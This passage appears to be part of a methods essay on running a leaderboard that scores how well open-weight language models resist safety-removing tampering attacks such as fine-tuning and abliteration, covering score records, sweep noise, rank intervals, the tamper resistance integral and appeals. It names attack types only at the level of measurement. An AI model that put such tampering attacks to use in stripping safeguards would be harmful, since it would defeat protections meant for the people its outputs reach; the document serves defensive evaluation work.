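The order of the steps matters, especially for a worst-case score. If a longer search with attack 1 would also have taken A to 0.85, then whichever change came first would account for the whole rise and the other would appear to have no effect. The changelog should therefore give the order. Fixing bugs first makes sense, so that later steps don't inherit them. To handle new entries, the maintainers can add a second rank that counts only the models in both releases.

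The log should also include changes to single results. MLCommons, the consortium behind the MLPerf speed tests for AI hardware and software, sometimes modifies or invalidates results after publication. A public log records these changes, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*.

### A record for each score

Readers also need to be able to trace each number to the run that produced it. The record for A in release 2 might look like this:

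| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Model A, with the hash of its files |
| Release | 2.0 |
| Worst-case score | 0.85 |
| Deciding attack | Attack 3 (next highest: attack 2, at 0.62) |
| Budget | 40 trials per attack, at most 1,024 steps each |
| Date of the deciding run | 14 March 2027 |
| Status | Re-run |

The deciding attack is the one that sets the worst-case score, and the next-highest result is what the score would be without it. If attack 3 turned out to be faulty, A would return to 0.62 and to first place. D would stay at 0.80 because its deciding attack is attack 1.

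The status needs a precise meaning because B's deciding run dates from release 1, even though B has since faced attack 3. "Re-run" should mean that the model has faced every attack in the current release. "Carried over" should mean that it hasn't, so the table shows its old score without a rank. "Withdrawn" scores should stay in the archive with the reason they were withdrawn, so that anyone who follows an old citation can find it.

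Without such records, even a small table can contain inconsistent scores. Dahlgren and Muhamed report 0.145 for the Llama model with the TAR defense in their ranking, but 0.161 in their discussion of it. They also report 0.316 for Llama 3.1 8B in one place and 0.314 in another. Neither difference would change a rank, but readers can't tell which figures are right.

### Noise in the best of 40 trials

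A worst-case score can change even if the maintainers repeat exactly the same sweep, partly because random measurement error makes the recorded score too high. If 40 tampered models are equally harmful and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest measurement will be about 0.04 too high on average. In a real sweep, most trials fall well short of the best. If only five are close, the excess is about 0.02. Retesting the highest-scoring model removes most of this error.

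Luck in training is different, because a lucky run produces a model that really is more harmful. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single trial scores $y$ or less. As *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) explains, the best of $k$ independent random trials then scores $y$ or less with probability

$$F(y)^k.$$

With 40 trials, the best one lands between the 94.4th and the 99.7th percentile of single trials in 80% of sweeps. Two properly run sweeps can therefore give different maxima, and running more trials moves the whole range up. (Optuna's trials aren't independent, so the formula is only a guide for *TamperBench*.) The paper also derives confidence bands for the curve of the best result against the number of trials. If that curve is still rising at 40 trials, more trials would probably raise the score.

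The maintainers need to repeat some real sweeps to estimate this variation. Resampling the 40 stored trials doesn't work well, because a resample includes the observed best trial about 64% of the time and can never contain a better one. At about 50 GPU-hours per sweep for an 8B model, three more sweeps of the deciding attack on each of five models would take 750 GPU-hours, or about $1,900 at the price assumed earlier.

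Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much seeds matter in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, using five random seeds with the same data and settings, and measured what fraction of 440 unsafe requests each copy fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a 1B Llama model's score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Testing the same copy five times also gave different results, and the spread was generally wider for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

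That range of 0.09 is more than twice the gap between the highest and lowest worst-case scores of the undefended 7–8B models in *TamperBench*. The comparison is rough because Fraser and colleagues used harmless data and single runs, and the best of 40 trials should vary less than a single run.

Seeds can also reverse an order. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) tests an attack on internal activations with three seeds. These are its results on one measure of success:

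| Model | Seed 42 | Seed 45 | Seed 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The Instruct model looks much safer than the base model with seed 42, which the paper uses for its main results, but less safe with seed 48. The paper describes this variation as not substantial, which is hard to accept if the goal is to rank the two models. On a second measure, both models scored at least 0.92 with every seed, so that measure is more stable but leaves almost no room to tell them apart.

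### Ranks with intervals

Two entries should share a rank when the gap between their scores is smaller than the noise. In the constructed example, suppose the scores from repeated sweeps of one model have a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between two models then has a standard deviation of about 0.028, so a gap of less than 0.055 could easily be due to chance.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, describe how to turn such comparisons into rank intervals. On a tampering leaderboard, an entry's best possible rank is one plus the number of entries that are significantly safer. Its worst possible rank is the total number of entries minus the number that are significantly less safe. For the four models, this gives:

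| Model | Rank in release 1 | Interval | Rank in release 2 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1–2 | 4 | 3–4 |
| B | 3 | 2–3 | 2 | 1–2 |
| C | 2 | 1–3 | 1 | 1–2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3–4 |

A is the only model whose two intervals don't overlap. The maintainers can announce that A has fallen, but not that C is now the safest. (With many comparisons, some gaps will look significant by chance. Neuhof and Benjamini correct for this, which would raise the threshold here to at most 0.075 and leave every interval the same.)

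In release 2, C and B can share first place, and D and A can share third. Release 1 is harder to group because A is too close to C to separate, and C is too close to B, but A and B differ by 0.08. One solution, from *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026), is to work down the table and keep adding entries to a tier as long as all their intervals share a rank. A, C and B could all be second, so they would form one tier, even though A is significantly safer than B. The leaderboard should therefore print the intervals next to the tiers.

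Xu and colleagues calculated their own intervals by resampling the test questions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, they drew 268 tasks at random, re-ranked all 173 entries, and repeated this 5,000 times. They drew fewer than 500 tasks because a full-size resample tends to make small chance gaps between equally good models look real.

Two entries tied for first place with 79.2%. Each came first in about 30% of the resamples, but the third-placed entry did so in 26%. The top tier had 13 entries with 80% intervals and 24 with 95% intervals, so a leaderboard should fix its confidence level before anyone sees the results.

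The leader's score also needs a correction, because the top entry's score tends to be inflated by luck. Xu and colleagues estimate that the leader's 79.2% is 0.9 percentage points too high. They checked the method on 14 benchmarks by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

A model can lead a tampering leaderboard by luck if its measured harmfulness came out too low. Each sweep pushes scores up, while ranking the models biases the leader's score downward, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. The method also accounts only for variation from the choice of test questions, so variation between sweeps or judges has to be estimated from repeated runs.

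The choice of what to count as one independent observation can affect the intervals more than the choice of formula. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 models on MMLU. When they treated every combination of a question and a prompt format as independent, each model got a single definite rank. When they treated each of the 57 subjects as one observation, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The models' average scores were the same both times. Harmful prompts also come in related groups, such as weapons or fraud, so treating each prompt as independent would probably make the intervals too narrow.

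A gap can also be real but too small to matter. The same tests can check whether one model is better by at least a set margin, such as 0.02. The maintainers should choose this margin in advance as well.

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the order of two models "statistically unresolved" if the interval for their difference includes zero. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports 95% intervals, the number of models it can't distinguish from the leader, and the number of neighboring pairs whose intervals don't overlap. In the constructed release 2, only one of the three neighboring pairs, B and D, is far enough apart to rank. With the same noise, the undefended 7–8B models in *TamperBench* would all share a rank.

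### Adding attacks to TamperTest's integral

The ranking by Dahlgren and Muhamed uses a score that would react to new attacks in a different way. Let $S(t)$ be a model's error rate on questions about dangerous biology at time $t$ during fine-tuning, and let $C(t)$ be its average accuracy on three general tests. With time scaled so that the 500 steps run from 0 to 1, the tamper resistance integral is

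$$\mathrm{TRI}=\int_0^1 S(t)\,C(t)\,dt.$$

Higher scores are better. The published scores average over four attacks, so they have the same weakness as average harmfulness. An attack that does nothing would raise the score of a model that the other attacks damage.

Averaging also undermines the way the integral combines safety and capability. Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply the two at each moment so that a model can't score well by being safe at one time and capable at another. But in their breakdown of each model's score, they average safety and capability over the attacks before multiplying. Suppose one attack leaves a model with safety 0.9 and capability 0.2, and another leaves it with 0.3 and 0.6. Each product is 0.18, but the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.24, so the model gets a higher score than under either attack.

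The maintainers could instead calculate the integral for each attack and keep the lowest. That score could only fall or stay the same as they added attacks. It would still need a utility constraint, because otherwise an attack that merely wrecks the model could set its score. A wrecked model that guesses on four-option questions has a safety of 0.75 and a capability of about 0.25, for a product of 0.19. A capable model that correctly answers 70% of the dangerous questions and 63% of the general ones also gets 0.19.

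Abliteration also has no training steps to integrate over. The simplest convention would be to apply the edit at the start and hold the result constant. Extending the runs from 500 steps to 1,000 would change what every score means, so the changelog should list it as a new metric.

Small differences in this ranking are also unreliable. When Dahlgren and Muhamed reduced the number of examples per training step from eight to four, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.314 to 0.292. They point out that this drop is small compared with the full range of scores, 0.145 to 0.358, which is a fair argument for trusting the top and bottom of the table. But third, fourth and fifth place are within 0.005 of one another. At 0.292, the model would drop from fifth to sixth if the other scores stayed the same, though a fair comparison would re-run the other models too.

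### Notice, appeals and citations

Before a release, the maintainers should send each entrant the draft score, the attack settings that produced it and a sample of the tampered model's answers. Two weeks would probably be enough for the entrant to find a wrong checkpoint or a prompt format that the model doesn't support. The entrant shouldn't be able to use that time to swap in a patched model, which should be listed as a new entry. This review period shouldn't delay a warning about a confirmed break.

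Entrants who appeal a score need to give their grounds in writing. They could reasonably object that the maintainers tested the wrong files, that the judge scored refusals as harmful, that the tampered model failed the utility constraint, or that the attack falls outside the threat model. "Our defense wasn't designed for this attack" wouldn't be enough by itself. Someone with no stake in the attack or in a rival defense should decide the appeal, and until then the entry should carry a note that an appeal is pending.

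In the constructed example, A's developers have a strong reason to appeal, because attack 3 moves their model from first place to last. If they show that attack 3 is faulty, the maintainers must remove its results for every model, which also returns C to 0.66. If they show only that the judge misread A's answers, the maintainers should still check the other models for the same mistake.

Appeals can also bias the scores. Developers will look hard for errors that make their model seem dangerous but have little reason to report errors that make it seem safe. If the maintainers correct only the errors that entrants report, scores will drift downward. The maintainers can counter this by auditing a few randomly chosen entries in each release and letting outsiders challenge scores that look too low.

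Papers that quote a score should specify which test it came from. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* are a good model. Anyone who cites an MLPerf result must add a footnote with the benchmark suite, its version, the date and source of retrieval, and an identifier for the result. If MLCommons hasn't reviewed the result, they must include that in the footnote too.

A citation for the constructed example might read: "Model A, worst-case harmfulness 0.85 (attack 3, 40 trials), release 2.0, rank interval 3–4 of 4, retrieved 2 April 2027." The identifier should lead to the score record, and the maintainers should keep old releases online. A paper that compares a new defense with A should take both scores from the same release. If the new defense can only be tested on release 1, the paper can compare it with A's old score of 0.62, but should add that A's score has since risen to 0.85.
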